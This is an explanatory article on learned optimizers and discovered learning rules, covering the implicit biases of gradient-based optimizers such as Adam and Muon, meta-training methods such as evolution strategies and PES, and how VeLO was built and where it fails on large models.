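# Learned optimizers and discovered learning rules: what is known about their implicit biases

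## What is a learning rule, and what is its implicit bias?

A learning rule is the procedure that changes a neural network's weights during training. The weights are the network's adjustable numbers. A large language model has billions of them, and they are close to random before training. The rule uses data and the network's errors on that data to compute a change to each weight. People wrote nearly all the rules in common use, but some researchers now have a computer find the rule, either by training a small neural network to act as the rule or by evolving a short program. In this search, an inner loop trains a model with the current version of the rule, and an outer loop adjusts the rule based on how well the training went.

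Most rules start from the gradient. The loss is a single number for how wrong the network's outputs are on the training data. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises when that weight alone increases a little. Backpropagation computes this list by working backwards from the output layer with the chain rule of calculus. It changes no weights. That job falls to the optimizer, which takes the gradient and computes a step. The simplest optimizer is gradient descent,

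$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g_t,$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient at step $t$ and $\eta$ is the learning rate, or step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates $g_t$ from a random handful of examples, and momentum replaces it with a running average of recent gradients. Adam, a very widely used optimizer for deep networks, keeps two running averages for every weight: $m_t$ tracks the gradient and $v_t$ tracks its square. At each step $m$ keeps a fraction $\beta_1$ of its old value and takes the remaining share from the new gradient, and $v$ does the same with the squared gradient and a fraction $\beta_2$. Adam then divides the first average by the square root of the second:

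$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon}.$$

The stability constant $\epsilon$, usually $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero, and several theorems depend on it. Because of the division, a weight with small, steady gradients moves about as far as a weight with large ones. If both $\beta$s are set to zero and $\epsilon$ is dropped, Adam becomes sign descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every weight by exactly $\eta$, up or down.

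Discovered rules differ in how much of this pipeline the search replaces:

- Only the step. Backpropagation supplies the gradient as usual, and a small trained network turns it into a weight change. This is a learned optimizer, and VeLO is a prominent example.
- The whole algorithm. AutoML-Zero evolved complete programs out of elementary mathematical operations, so the search had to find the model and its way of learning together.
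- A local rule without a supplied gradient. A plasticity rule changes each connection using signals available at that connection, such as the activity of the two neurons it joins.
- The targets of reinforcement learning. Here an agent receives rewards, not right answers, and something has to convert rewards into targets for the network's outputs. The search finds the conversion. An ordinary optimizer then fits the network to the targets.

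This classification is based on what the search learns, not on how the result is written. Lion, for instance, was found by a search over programs and fits in a few lines of code, but it takes a gradient and returns a step, so it is grouped with VeLO. The distinction matters because the theorems on implicit bias described here all assume a rule that receives the gradient, so they apply fairly directly to learned optimizers but hardly at all to plasticity rules.

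### Two weights and one equation

Large networks usually have more weights than they need to fit their training data, so many settings of the weights fit it equally well. These settings can give different outputs on other inputs. A learning rule's implicit bias is its tendency to reach some of these settings rather than others. This tendency comes from how the rule updates the weights, not from a term in the loss.

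Two weights are enough to see this. Take a model that multiplies its two inputs by $w_1$ and $w_2$ and adds the results, and give it one training example with inputs $(1, 2)$ and right answer 5. Any weights with $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$ fit perfectly: $(5,0)$, $(3,1)$, $(-1,3)$ and the rest of an infinite line. Now start from $(0,0)$ and minimize half the squared error, whose gradient is

$$(w_1 + 2w_2 - 5)\cdot(1,\,2).$$

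The bracket shrinks as training goes on, but the direction $(1,2)$ never changes. Gradient descent therefore moves from the origin along the ray through $(1,2)$ and meets the line of solutions at $(1,2)$. The ray is perpendicular to the line, so $(1,2)$ is the solution nearest the origin, which means it has the smallest Euclidean norm $\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2}$.

Sign descent keeps only the signs of the coefficients 1 and 2, so both weights grow by the same amount at each step until they reach $(5/3,\,5/3)$. The steps have to shrink for the weights to settle there, since with a fixed step they can oscillate across the line. Of all the solutions, this one has the smallest maximum absolute entry, because if neither weight exceeds $c$ in absolute value, then $w_1 + 2w_2$ is at most $3c$, so $c$ must be at least $5/3$. Coordinate descent moves only the weight with the largest gradient entry, which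 here is always $w_2$, so it ends at $(0,\,2.5)$, the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values.

| Rule | End point | Euclidean norm | Largest entry | Sum of absolute values | Output for the new input (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | 2.24 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Sign descent | (1.67, 1.67) | 2.36 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| Coordinate descent | (0, 2.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

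All three have zero training error. Their answers on the new input differ by more than a factor of two, and the training data give no reason to prefer one over another.

Each of these rules is steepest descent, which takes the step that lowers the loss fastest for its length, where length is measured by a chosen norm. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) showed in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* that, for squared error, steepest descent under a norm does not always find the solution smallest in that norm. The gradient-descent half of the example does generalize. In linear regression with more weights than training examples, every gradient is a combination of the training inputs, so the weights can only move within the space those inputs span, and gradient descent ends at the solution closest to its starting point whatever the step size. Steepest descent under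 other norms has no such guarantee. With two training examples and three weights, steepest descent under the $\ell_{4/3}$ norm (a norm between the sum of absolute values and the Euclidean one) reached a solution that depended on the step size, and it missed the minimum-norm solution even as the steps became infinitesimally small. The gradient's direction stays fixed with a single training example but can change during training with two, so the solution can depend on the path the weights take.

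### What theorists have proved about designed rules

In classification, data are linearly separable if some linear model gets every training label right. Training a linear model on such data with the logistic loss, the standard choice, never brings the loss to zero, because larger weights always make a correct model more confident and lower the loss further. The weights therefore grow forever, and only their direction can settle. Theorists study the margin, which is the lowest score in favour of the right label across the training examples, after the weights are scaled to length one.

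Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on separable data converges in direction to the separator with the largest Euclidean margin. The result holds from any starting point, provided the loss is smooth and decreasing with an exponential tail and the fixed step size is small enough. Intuitively, as the weights grow, each example's contribution to the gradient decays exponentially in its score, so the lowest-scoring examples soon supply nearly all of the gradient. The weights then become a combination of those few examples, which is the condition a maximum-margin separator satisfies.

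The convergence is extremely slow. The loss falls like $1/t$, but the gap between the margin and its maximum falls only like $1/\log t$, so halving the gap requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The theorem therefore describes the limit that training moves toward, and a real run stops long before reaching it.

Gunasekar and colleagues proved that, on separable data with the exponential loss and small enough steps, steepest descent under any norm maximizes the margin measured in that norm. Adam resembles sign descent, which is steepest descent under the $\ell_\infty$ norm. This suggests that Adam maximizes the $\ell_\infty$ margin, which is the margin after the weights are scaled by their largest absolute entry. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) proved this in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* for linear models trained by Adam without $\epsilon$,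 assuming that the learning rate decays towards zero and the initial gradient has no zero entries.

Removing $\epsilon$ from Adam changes which margin training favours. As training proceeds, the gradients shrink towards zero and eventually become tiny next to $\epsilon$. The denominator in Adam's formula is then effectively $\epsilon$ for every weight, so Adam becomes gradient descent with momentum. Earlier work that Zhang and colleagues discuss proved that this happens and that it leads to the Euclidean margin. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, extended the result without $\epsilon$ to many classes and then ran the version with $\epsilon$. The weights first headed for the largest-entry margin and later shifted towards the Euclidean one. They judge that the shift would take unrealistically long with constants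 as small as practitioners use. The theorem without $\epsilon$ is therefore probably the better guide to real runs, even though those runs include $\epsilon$.

Batch size can also affect an optimizer's implicit bias. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) proves that, on some datasets, Adam converges to the Euclidean maximum-margin classifier when it processes one example at a time. By contrast, sign descent with momentum converges to the $\ell_\infty$ maximum-margin classifier at any batch size.

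Muon, a newer optimizer that has drawn much attention for training language models, raises the same difficulty more acutely. It treats a layer's weights as a matrix. The singular values of a matrix are the amounts by which it stretches space along perpendicular directions. Muon sets all the nonzero singular values of the update to one, so the step is the same size in each of those directions ($U\Sigma V^\top$ becomes $UV^\top$). This is steepest descent under the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value. Fan and colleagues proved that Muon without momentum maximizes the spectral-norm margin in linear classification.

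Finding $UV^\top$ exactly takes a lot of computation, so practical Muon approximates it. It divides the gradient by its own norm plus a constant of $10^{-7}$, then applies five rounds of a polynomial approximation called Newton–Schulz iteration. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, proved that this version selects the maximum margin in the Frobenius norm (the Euclidean norm of the matrix's entries), as gradient descent does. The constant causes this, as it does in Adam. Once the gradient is small next to the constant, the divisor is nearly constant and the polynomial is nearly linear, so the update is nearly a multiple of the gradient. The remaining errors add up to a finite amount while the weights grow without bound, so the errors cannot change the weights' final direction.

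Their smallest example is the two-weight problem again. For a single training matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal, gradient descent ends with diagonal weights in the ratio 2:1 and exact Muon with 1:1. Without the constant, but with a single round of the simpler cubic version of the polynomial, the ratio is 11:7, which maximizes neither margin.

This result is better evidence of how sensitive these theorems are to small details than of what Muon does to a language model. The proof requires a step size proportional to the constant. With the default settings, no momentum, logistic loss and data of unit norm, the step size must be less than one billionth, far smaller than any in ordinary use. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the conclusion may well hold more widely. As with Adam, though, any actual run may end well before it reaches the limit.

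The results above concern linear models. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the results for Adam and Muon to networks whose output is multiplied by a fixed power of $c$ when all the weights are multiplied by $c > 0$, such as networks without bias terms that use squared ReLU units. The extension requires more assumptions: training proceeds in infinitesimal steps with a decaying learning rate, Muon orthogonalizes exactly, and Adam lacks its $\epsilon$. They also assume, without proving it, that the direction of the weights converges. The conclusion is weaker too, because they show only that the limit satisfies the first-order (KKT) conditions for maximizing the margin, and in a nonconvex problem a point can satisfy these without being the maximum.

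### Beyond the simple models

No theorem of this kind covers a transformer trained on text for a fixed number of steps with weight decay and a learning-rate schedule. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep-learning theory, Zhao (2026) treats the subject as a family of partly overlapping explanations, each valid under its own assumptions. For example, a theorem about very wide networks may explain why training converges but not how the network learns its features. The difference between how well people understand designed and learned optimizers is therefore one of degree. Theorists can prove where an idealized version of Adam ends up in an idealized model, but nobody can derive from Adam's formula which solution a language model will reach.

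There is some evidence that the theory applies at larger scale. *OLion* (Wang, Shen and Zhang, 2026) tracked weight matrices during the training of GPT-2 small, an early language model that is tiny by today's standards. Adam kept the largest entry small and Muon kept the spectral norm small, as the linear theory would suggest. However, weight norms can differ without causing a difference in behaviour that a user would notice.

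Neural networks have many minima, and in the position paper *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that the choice of optimizer affects which kind training finds, and so which functions a given architecture can learn in practice. They criticize the field for judging optimizers almost entirely by speed, a habit from convex problems, where every good optimizer ends at an equally good minimum. In one experiment, they trained a small network on three scrambled versions of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, one after another. They compared SGD, AdamW (Adam with a separate shrinkage of the weights) and Shampoo, which also takes account of how changes to one weight affect the gradient of another. They tuned each optimizer separately and stopped each task early based on test error. The Shampoo network forgot less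 of the earlier tasks, and its internal representation occupied fewer dimensions, even from an identical starting point. In a second test, where a network learned the digits two classes at a time, accuracy on the earlier classes fell much more sharply under Adam than under Shampoo, and lowering Adam's learning rate did not help.

They describe these examples as closer to thought experiments than to a methodological contribution, which seems right. Experiments with tiny networks trained on digits show that the effect exists, but not how large it is in big models.

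Two runs can also differ because one has trained further than the other. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, dealt with this by comparing runs at equal training loss. In their controlled experiments, this removed most of the effect of the learning rate. But changing the exponent on $v_t$ in Adam's denominator, which moves the optimizer between plain momentum and Adam, still affected how updates were distributed across the weights. Comparing runs at equal training loss is sensible for learned optimizers too, since many of them also change the speed of training.

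In every result above, the implicit bias depends on how the model is parameterized as well as on the learning rule. For example, if we store the second weight in $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$ in different units, as $w_2 = v/2$, the equation becomes $w_1 + v = 5$. Gradient descent from zero now ends at $w_1 = v = 2.5$, which is $(2.5,\,1.25)$ in the old units instead of $(1,2)$. Sign descent ends at the same point, so the two rules no longer reach different solutions, even though the model can express the same set of functions as before.

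Ordinary architecture choices have similar effects. Gunasekar and colleagues discuss replacing a weight matrix $W$ with a product $UV^\top$, in effect a two-layer network without nonlinearities, and running gradient descent on the factors. The available solutions are the same as before, but training often favors those with a small sum of singular values, which tend to have low rank, whereas gradient descent on $W$ itself would favor those with a small Frobenius norm. This dependence on architecture is one reason to take seriously the view that the loss landscape matters more than the optimizer.

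## How is an optimizer itself trained?

Adam has four adjustable parameters, $\eta$, $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\epsilon$, which are few enough to tune by trial and error. A learned optimizer usually has a thousand or more, so researchers train these parameters in an outer loop.

The idea of training a learning rule is older than deep learning. *Learning a synaptic learning rule* (Bengio, Bengio and Cloutier, 1991) treated the rule for changing a synapse as a parametric function that took only local inputs and was the same in many neurons. It proposed fitting the function's parameters by gradient descent or genetic algorithms. *On the Optimization of a Synaptic Learning Rule* (Bengio, Bengio and colleagues, 1997), which dates from a 1992 conference, added a theoretical analysis of how such a rule generalizes. These plasticity rules did not use gradients from backpropagation. In 2001, Younger,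 Hochreiter and their colleagues instead fed the output of backpropagation in one network into a second network that did the learning.

*Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues, 2016) scaled this approach up to larger networks. Its optimizer was an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from one step to the next, with two layers of 20 units. The LSTM handled each weight separately, computing the weight's update from its gradient and a memory kept for that weight. It used the same parameters for every weight, which kept the optimizer small and let it train networks of any size. Because it handled each weight separately, the update to one weight could not depend on the gradient of another, which is also true of Adam.

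One learned optimizer was meta-trained on 100-step training runs of an MNIST classifier with 20 hidden sigmoid units. It beat Adam and three other standard optimizers with tuned learning rates, and it stayed ahead when the classifier had 40 hidden units or a second hidden layer. It stopped working when ReLUs replaced the sigmoid units, because the gradients changed too much for a rule fitted to sigmoid networks.

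### Two loops and one learning rate

Meta-training repeats four steps:

1. Sample a task, which means a dataset, a network to train on it and random starting weights.
2. In the inner loop, train the network with the current rule for a chosen number of steps, called the horizon.
3. Score the run with the meta-objective, for example the training loss at the end.
4. Take one step of the outer loop, which changes the rule's parameters so that the score improves.

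The simplest learned optimizer has one parameter. Suppose the rule is gradient descent with a learning rate $a$, and the task is to minimize $\tfrac12 h w^2$ from $w=1$ in two steps. The constant $h$ is the curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises away from its minimum. The gradient is $hw$, so each step multiplies $w$ by $1-ah$, and the final loss is

$$L(a) = \tfrac12\, h\,(1-ah)^4 .$$

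For $h=1$ the best learning rate is 1, and for $h=4$ it is 0.25. If both tasks count equally, setting the derivative of the summed losses to zero gives $(1-a)^3 = 16\,(4a-1)^3$, so $a \approx 0.32$. This value is much nearer to 0.25 than to 1 because steps that are too long leave a higher loss than steps that are too short. With $a=1$ the loss on the $h=4$ task rises from 2 to 162, whereas with $a=0.25$ the loss on the $h=1$ task still falls from 0.5 to 0.16.

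The learned rule therefore depends on the mix of training tasks. If nine tasks in ten have $h=1$, the best $a$ rises to 0.38. The best $a$ also depends on the horizon. When the two tasks are equally common, it is 0.26 for one step, 0.32 for two and 0.38 for ten, and it approaches 0.40 as the horizon grows. A value of 0.38 could therefore result from either a lopsided task mix or a longer horizon.

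### Why not backpropagate through the whole run?

Each inner step is differentiable, so the chain rule can in principle give the gradient of the final loss with respect to the rule's parameters, working back through every step. Andrychowicz and colleagues used this method with two simplifications. They split each 100-step run into 20-step pieces, and they ignored the effect of the optimizer's parameters on later gradients to avoid computing second derivatives. They also trained the optimizer to minimize the sum of the losses at all steps, because with only the last step's loss, the earlier pieces would have provided no gradient.

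This works badly over long runs. In the one-weight example, the derivative of the final weight with respect to the learning rate is

$$\frac{dw_T}{da} = -T h\,(1-ah)^{T-1}.$$

With $h=4$ and $a=0.6$, each step multiplies the weight by $-1.4$, and after 100 steps the size of this derivative is about $10^{17}$. *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2018) derives the formula for many weights. The factor $1-ah$ becomes a matrix $I-aH$, where $H$ holds the second derivatives of the loss, and the formula multiplies these matrices together, one for each step of the run.

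In the one-weight case, the huge derivative correctly indicates that the run diverges. But the derivative can also explode when the run is stable. In another of their examples, they minimized $(w-4)(w-3)w^2$ from $w=-1.2$ using gradient descent with momentum, and treated the momentum as the parameter to learn. This loss has one minimum at $w=0$ and a deeper one near $w=3.5$. With low momentum, the weight settles at 0. With a little more, it crosses the hump into the deeper minimum, and with more still, it swings back and forth before settling in one of the two. After many steps, the final loss as a function of momentum is nearly flat except for some near-vertical cliffs, so its gradient is useless in most places and enormous at the cliffs.

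Metz and colleagues trained a small neural network with Adam for 40 steps at each of 100 learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484, a range of about 1%, with all randomness fixed. The weights were close together across runs at first but drastically different by the end.

Cutting runs into short pieces avoids exploding gradients but biases the result. In one experiment, this method was used to learn Adam's learning rate for an MNIST classifier. The learning rate started close to its best value, but training on short pieces moved it away and made the final performance worse. Summed over the run, the gradients from the short pieces pointed against the true gradient. A higher learning rate improved the score early in training and a slightly lower one improved it later, and using short pieces weighted these two effects incorrectly.

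### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies (ES) estimate the gradient without differentiating through the run. They perturb the rule's parameters at random, run the inner loop and see how the score changes. In the paired version, each random perturbation $\epsilon$ is tried with both signs. With $\theta$ for the rule's parameters, $L$ for the meta-objective and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the perturbations, one pair gives the estimate

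$$\hat g = \frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma^2}\,\bigl[L(\theta+\epsilon) - L(\theta-\epsilon)\bigr],$$

and ES averages this over many pairs. (Here $\epsilon$ has nothing to do with Adam's stability constant.)

For the task with $h=1$ at $a=0.5$, the exact derivative of the final loss is $-2(1-a)^3=-0.25$. With $\sigma=0.1$ and a first perturbation of $0.1$, the two runs end with losses of $0.0128$ at $a=0.6$ and $0.0648$ at $a=0.4$, so the estimate is $5\times(0.0128-0.0648)=-0.26$. Other draws are much further off. A perturbation of $0.05$ gives $-0.06$, and one of $0.2$ gives $-1.16$. The average estimate over all draws is $-0.28$.

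That average differs from $-0.25$ because ES computes the gradient of a smoothed objective, the expected score when the rule's parameters are jittered with standard deviation $\sigma$. Smoothing turns the cliffs into slopes that the outer loop can follow, which is the main reason ES works here. It also changes which rule scores best. In the example with both tasks, jitter of size 0.1 moves the best learning rate from 0.32 down to 0.26, because slightly larger values do badly on the $h=4$ task and smoothing averages their scores into those of nearby values. With jitter of 0.01, the best value hardly moves. So ES is itself biased towards rules that still work when their parameters change a little.

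ES doesn't need to store the intermediate steps, can use scores that have no derivative, such as accuracy, and is easy to spread over many machines. But its gradient estimates are noisy, so Metz and colleagues combined them with estimates from backpropagation, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. At the start of meta-training, the backpropagation estimate had about five orders of magnitude less variance than the ES estimate. By the end it had about twenty orders of magnitude more, so the combined estimate came almost entirely from ES.

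### Persistent evolution strategies

Plain ES needs two complete training runs for every pair and updates the rule only when they finish. Cutting the runs into pieces allows more frequent updates but brings back the bias. In the two-step example, let $a_1$ and $a_2$ stand for the learning rate in the first and second steps, so that with $h=1$ the final loss is $\tfrac12(1-a_1)^2(1-a_2)^2$. At $a=0.5$, the derivative is $-0.125$ through each of $a_1$ and $a_2$. If each piece is one step long, truncated ES treats the weight at the start of the second step as fixed, so it finds only the $-0.125$ through $a_2$, half the true slope.

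Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, recover the missing half with a small change in bookkeeping. Persistent evolution strategies (PES) keep a separate copy of the inner model for every perturbed rule and let each copy carry on from one piece to the next. Every copy gets a fresh perturbation at each piece, and the method keeps a running sum of all the perturbations that copy has had. It then multiplies the loss on the current piece by this sum:

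$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\xi^{(i)}_t L^{(i)}_t, \qquad \xi^{(i)}_t = \epsilon^{(i)}_1 + \dots + \epsilon^{(i)}_t .$$

$i$ indexes the copies and $t$ indexes the pieces. The sum is the right multiplier because the loss on a late piece depends on every perturbation up to that point. They proved that the estimate is unbiased for the smoothed objective.

In their test on a learned optimizer, the inner task was to train a small network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each 1,000-step run was split into pieces of four steps, so the outer loop could update up to 250 times per run. PES reached lower losses than truncated ES, and its results varied less between random initializations of the optimizer.

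PES also has drawbacks. It has to store each copy's state and accumulated perturbation. The accumulated perturbation gets noisier as the pieces add up, although in a small language-modelling test the variance fell at first as the sequence was cut more finely, then rose linearly. If the outer loop changes the rule in the middle of a run, older versions of the rule produced part of the inner model's current state. Small outer steps limit this problem but slow meta-training.

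### Inside VeLO

The LSTM of 2016 treated every weight separately. Wichrowska, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017), in *Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize*, added two levels above it, with a recurrent network for each tensor (an array of weights, such as one layer's weight matrix) and another for the whole model. They meta-trained this optimizer on small toy problems, none of which involved neural networks, but it could still train large image classifiers for thousands of steps. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020), in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, kept an LSTM for each tensor but replaced the recurrent network for each weight with a small feedforward one. They meta-trained on about 6,000 tasks, first with ES on pieces of 240 to 360 steps and then, once progress stalled, with PES. Performance on held-out tasks improved as they added meta-training tasks.

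VeLO, which Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, describe, also has two levels. The upper one is an LSTM with 512 hidden units that runs once per tensor at every step. It never receives the gradients of individual weights, only summaries:

- Progress through training, as nine numbers that switch from about $-1$ to about $1$ at different points in the run. The user therefore has to state the total number of steps in advance.
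- The trend of the training loss over ten timescales, on a scale where $-1$ means roughly that the loss is falling and $1$ that it is diverging.
- Statistics of the tensor, such as the variance of its running gradient averages and the mean and variance of its squared gradients.
- The number of dimensions of the tensor, which distinguishes a matrix from a vector of biases, for example.

The lower level is a feedforward network with two hidden layers of four units, which runs once for every weight. It takes features such as running averages of that weight's gradient and returns the numbers that determine that weight's update. It has to be tiny because a model can have billions of weights but far fewer tensors. Even so, VeLO takes about 46 times as long per weight as SGD.

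A network with four units per layer can do little if it has to treat every layer of every model the same way. In the 2020 optimizer, the LSTM passed its outputs to the small network as extra inputs. In VeLO, the LSTM instead generates the small network's weights, which makes it a hypernetwork. Meta-training produces a bank of weight sets for the small network. At each step, the LSTM outputs coefficients for each tensor, and VeLO uses them to compute a weighted sum of the sets, which gives the small network's weights for that tensor. The small network can therefore apply different update rules to early and late layers, and these rules can change during the run.

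The LSTM also outputs a step-size control $c_{\text{lr}}$. The paper gives the change to a weight in tensor $p$ as

$$\Delta p = 0.001\; d\; e^{0.001\,c_{\text{lr}}}\;\lVert p\rVert_2,$$

where $d$ is an output of the small network and $\lVert p\rVert_2$ is the Euclidean norm of the tensor. The small network also has a second output, $m$, which the text lists among the quantities that set the update but the formula leaves out. It probably scales the step through another exponential, as its counterpart did in 2020. In either case the step is proportional to the size of the tensor, which is not true of SGD or Adam.

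Finally, VeLO shares information between tensors. A small network processes each tensor's features, and VeLO takes the maximum of each resulting feature across all tensors. It adds this maximum to each tensor's own features before they enter the LSTM, so the update to one layer can depend on the features of other layers. This description follows the paper's appendix. A diagram in the main text instead shows VeLO taking the maximum over the LSTMs' outputs and feeding it back to them, but the purpose is the same.

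VeLO has more freedom than any of the designed rules in the previous section. It can in effect change its geometry from layer to layer and from step to step, whereas steepest descent uses one norm throughout training. VeLO also depends on a planned end point, so it fits poorly with theorems about where training goes as the number of steps tends to infinity.

### The tasks

Metz and colleagues needed more training tasks than any existing collection offered, so they wrote a program to generate them. The program picks a type of model, a dataset and settings such as depth, width, batch size and activation function. The models include image classifiers, autoencoders, recurrent and transformer language models, and other learned optimizers. They are tiny by current standards. The plain feedforward classifiers, for example, have at most 128 units per layer and take images no larger than 32 by 32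 pixels.

The program also modifies many tasks at random. It may lower the numerical precision, delay the gradients by a few steps or replace them with noisy estimates. In five tasks out of seven, it stores the weights in different units. The scaling factors can be as extreme as 1,000 and are set for the whole model, for each tensor or for each weight. The same kind of change moved gradient descent's end point in the two-weight example. Meta-training on many choices of units should push the optimizer towards rules that depend less on them, though this is an inference from the design, not a measured effect.

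Training speed largely determined the mix of tasks. The program first drew a limit on the time per training step, then looked for a task that fit, using a neural network to predict how long each candidate would take. The most likely limit was 20 microseconds, and at that limit the program drew only from autoencoders and image classifiers other than residual networks. Language models became eligible only at longer limits. Later stages of meta-training used larger tasks but still favored faster ones, regardless of how often people want to train such models.

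Losses on different tasks have different scales, so averaging them directly would let some tasks dominate. Metz and colleagues instead rescaled the outer gradient from each task to length one before averaging, which gives each task equal weight regardless of how much its loss would change. In the learning-rate example, the two tasks' gradients would cancel exactly at every $a$ between 0.25 and 1, so the outer loop would not favor 0.32 over any other value in that range. If nine tasks in ten had $h=1$, the outer loop would raise $a$ all the way to 1, where training on the other tasks diverges. With thousands of parameters, gradients from different tasks will rarely be exactly opposed. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that the method no longer has a well-defined meta-objective, but it worked better than their attempts to rescale the losses by hand.

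### The objective, the curriculum and the bill

For each task, VeLO's meta-objective is the training loss at the end of the run, so performance on unseen data does not affect the score. Earlier work mostly used the average loss over the whole run, which rewards fast early progress. Metz and colleagues found that targeting the final loss produced a lower final loss, although the loss may plateau or rise for part of the run. Because only the final loss counts, they used plain ES on complete runs instead of PES on parts of runs. The two runs in each pair shared starting weights and batches of data, so that differences in score came from the rule rather than from chance.

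Complete runs are expensive, so they began with small tasks and short horizons. The number of inner steps varied from run to run, at first between 200 and 20,000. Meta-training then went through four phases:

| Phase | What changed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smallest tasks, about 131,000 per outer update, for about 17 days | Cheap early progress |
| 2 | Medium-sized tasks, about 41,000 per update | The optimizer was overfitting to the small tasks |
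| 3 | Return to an earlier checkpoint, about 82,000 tasks per update | Training diverged on some evaluation tasks |
| 4 | Larger tasks, horizons of up to 200,000 steps | Poor results on long runs |

People made these changes by hand while watching the results on evaluation tasks, especially those where VeLO did worst. Their judgement was therefore a kind of third loop around the other two, and no formula describes how it shaped the final rule. Metz and colleagues call the procedure "relatively ad-hoc and not easily replicated".

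They estimate that meta-training used about 4,000 TPU-months in total (a TPU is Google's specialized chip for machine learning). It ran for about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 chips, so the estimate is based on the peak number of chips and the true total may be somewhat lower. Many of these were otherwise idle inference chips scattered around the world, and their matrix units ran at less than 10% of capacity because the tasks were so small.

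Meta-training VeLO took so much compute that Metz and colleagues could do only one full-scale run. In their 2018 experiments, they had meta-trained the same small optimizer from several random initializations, and its performance varied between them. No such comparison exists for VeLO, so it is hard to know which of its properties come from its meta-training tasks and objective and which would differ in a second run.

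## Do learned optimizers hold up on large models?

VeLO did very well on small models. Metz and colleagues tested it on 83 tasks, each small enough to train in under an hour on one chip, and counted how many steps Adam needed to match the training loss that VeLO reached in 10,000 steps. They gave Adam the best of 15 learning rates and ran VeLO once per task with no tuning. Adam needed more steps on every task, over 4 times as many on about half of them and over 16 times as many on more than 14%. VeLO also beat NAdamW, a variant of Adam, on more than 85% of tasks, even though they tried 1,000 combinations of NAdamW's settings on each task, including schedules that lower the learning rate towards the end of the run.

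The comparison with NAdamW is fairer because VeLO also adjusts its step sizes over a run and can time them to the planned end. All these figures count training steps rather than hours. The 83 tasks also resemble the ones in VeLO's meta-training. VeLO matched or beat the best of 20 Adam runs on five of six larger workloads from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks.

### Where VeLO fails

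Metz and colleagues also reported that VeLO's performance relative to other optimizers dropped once models passed about 500 million parameters. With image transformers, it matched a heavily tuned Adam on the smaller models, began to fall behind at about 300 million parameters and clearly trailed at 650 million. They also used VeLO to train an 8-billion-parameter language model in a single run on 160 billion tokens (word pieces). After the same number of steps, it had done worse than an untuned Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam, even though VeLO's batches were four times as large. Few of VeLO's meta-training tasks involved models with even 25 million parameters.

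Instability was part of the problem. On a language model with 100 million parameters, many VeLO runs diverged because the activations, the numbers that pass between layers, grew until they caused precision errors. VeLO's steps grow in proportion to the magnitude of the weight tensor, which may have made this worse. Adding a little weight decay stabilized the runs at this size, though it gave users a setting to tune. The 8-billion-parameter run was unstable even with weight decay.

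Long runs were also a problem for VeLO, which was meta-trained on runs of up to 200,000 steps. On a graph network that predicts the energies of crystals, it did far better than a tuned baseline in runs of up to about 150,000 steps. In runs of 200,000 steps or more, its results got worse, both in absolute terms and relative to the baseline.

VeLO's meta-training always started from random weights, so it didn't cover continued training either. Metz and colleagues split 20,000-step runs into two parts on 620 tasks and tried four ways of joining them. Running past the planned end gave the worst final loss in 52% of tasks. Resetting VeLO's memory often made the loss spike and then only partly recover. The loss also spiked when VeLO continued training a model that another optimizer had started. The best method kept VeLO's memory and updated its input for the total number of steps. An uninterrupted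 run beat this method in only 54% of tasks, so most of the damage from splitting a run is avoidable when VeLO did the earlier training.

In reinforcement learning, a simulated four-legged robot trained with VeLO learned to walk but earned considerably less reward than one trained with default Adam. When evolution strategies supplied the gradients, the VeLO-trained robot only learned to stand still. Language model developers routinely continue training on new data and then apply reinforcement learning, so these weaknesses would matter even if learned optimizers worked well on large models.

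### An independent test

In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) compared VeLO with five designed optimizers on four MLCommons workloads: classifying photographs (ImageNet), reconstructing MRI scans (FastMRI), predicting clicks on advertisements (Criteo) and predicting properties of molecules (OGBG). They left the designed optimizers at default settings. For each workload they set a time limit and a target, which was the best median result any optimizer had reached after 75% of the limit. They scored each optimizer on how long it took to reach the targets, and an optimizer that is fastest on every workload scores 1.

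| Optimizer | Training score | Training targets reached | Validation score | Validation targets reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.00 | 4 of 4 | 0.24 | 1 of 4 |
| NAdamW | 0.36 | 2 | 0.49 | 2 |
| NAdam | 0.24 | 1 | 0.00 | 0 |
| VeLO, told the full run length | 0.19 | 1 | 0.71 | 3 |
| VeLO, told 75% of it | 0.16 | 1 | 0.74 | 3 |

The other two optimizers, both SGD with momentum, reached no targets.

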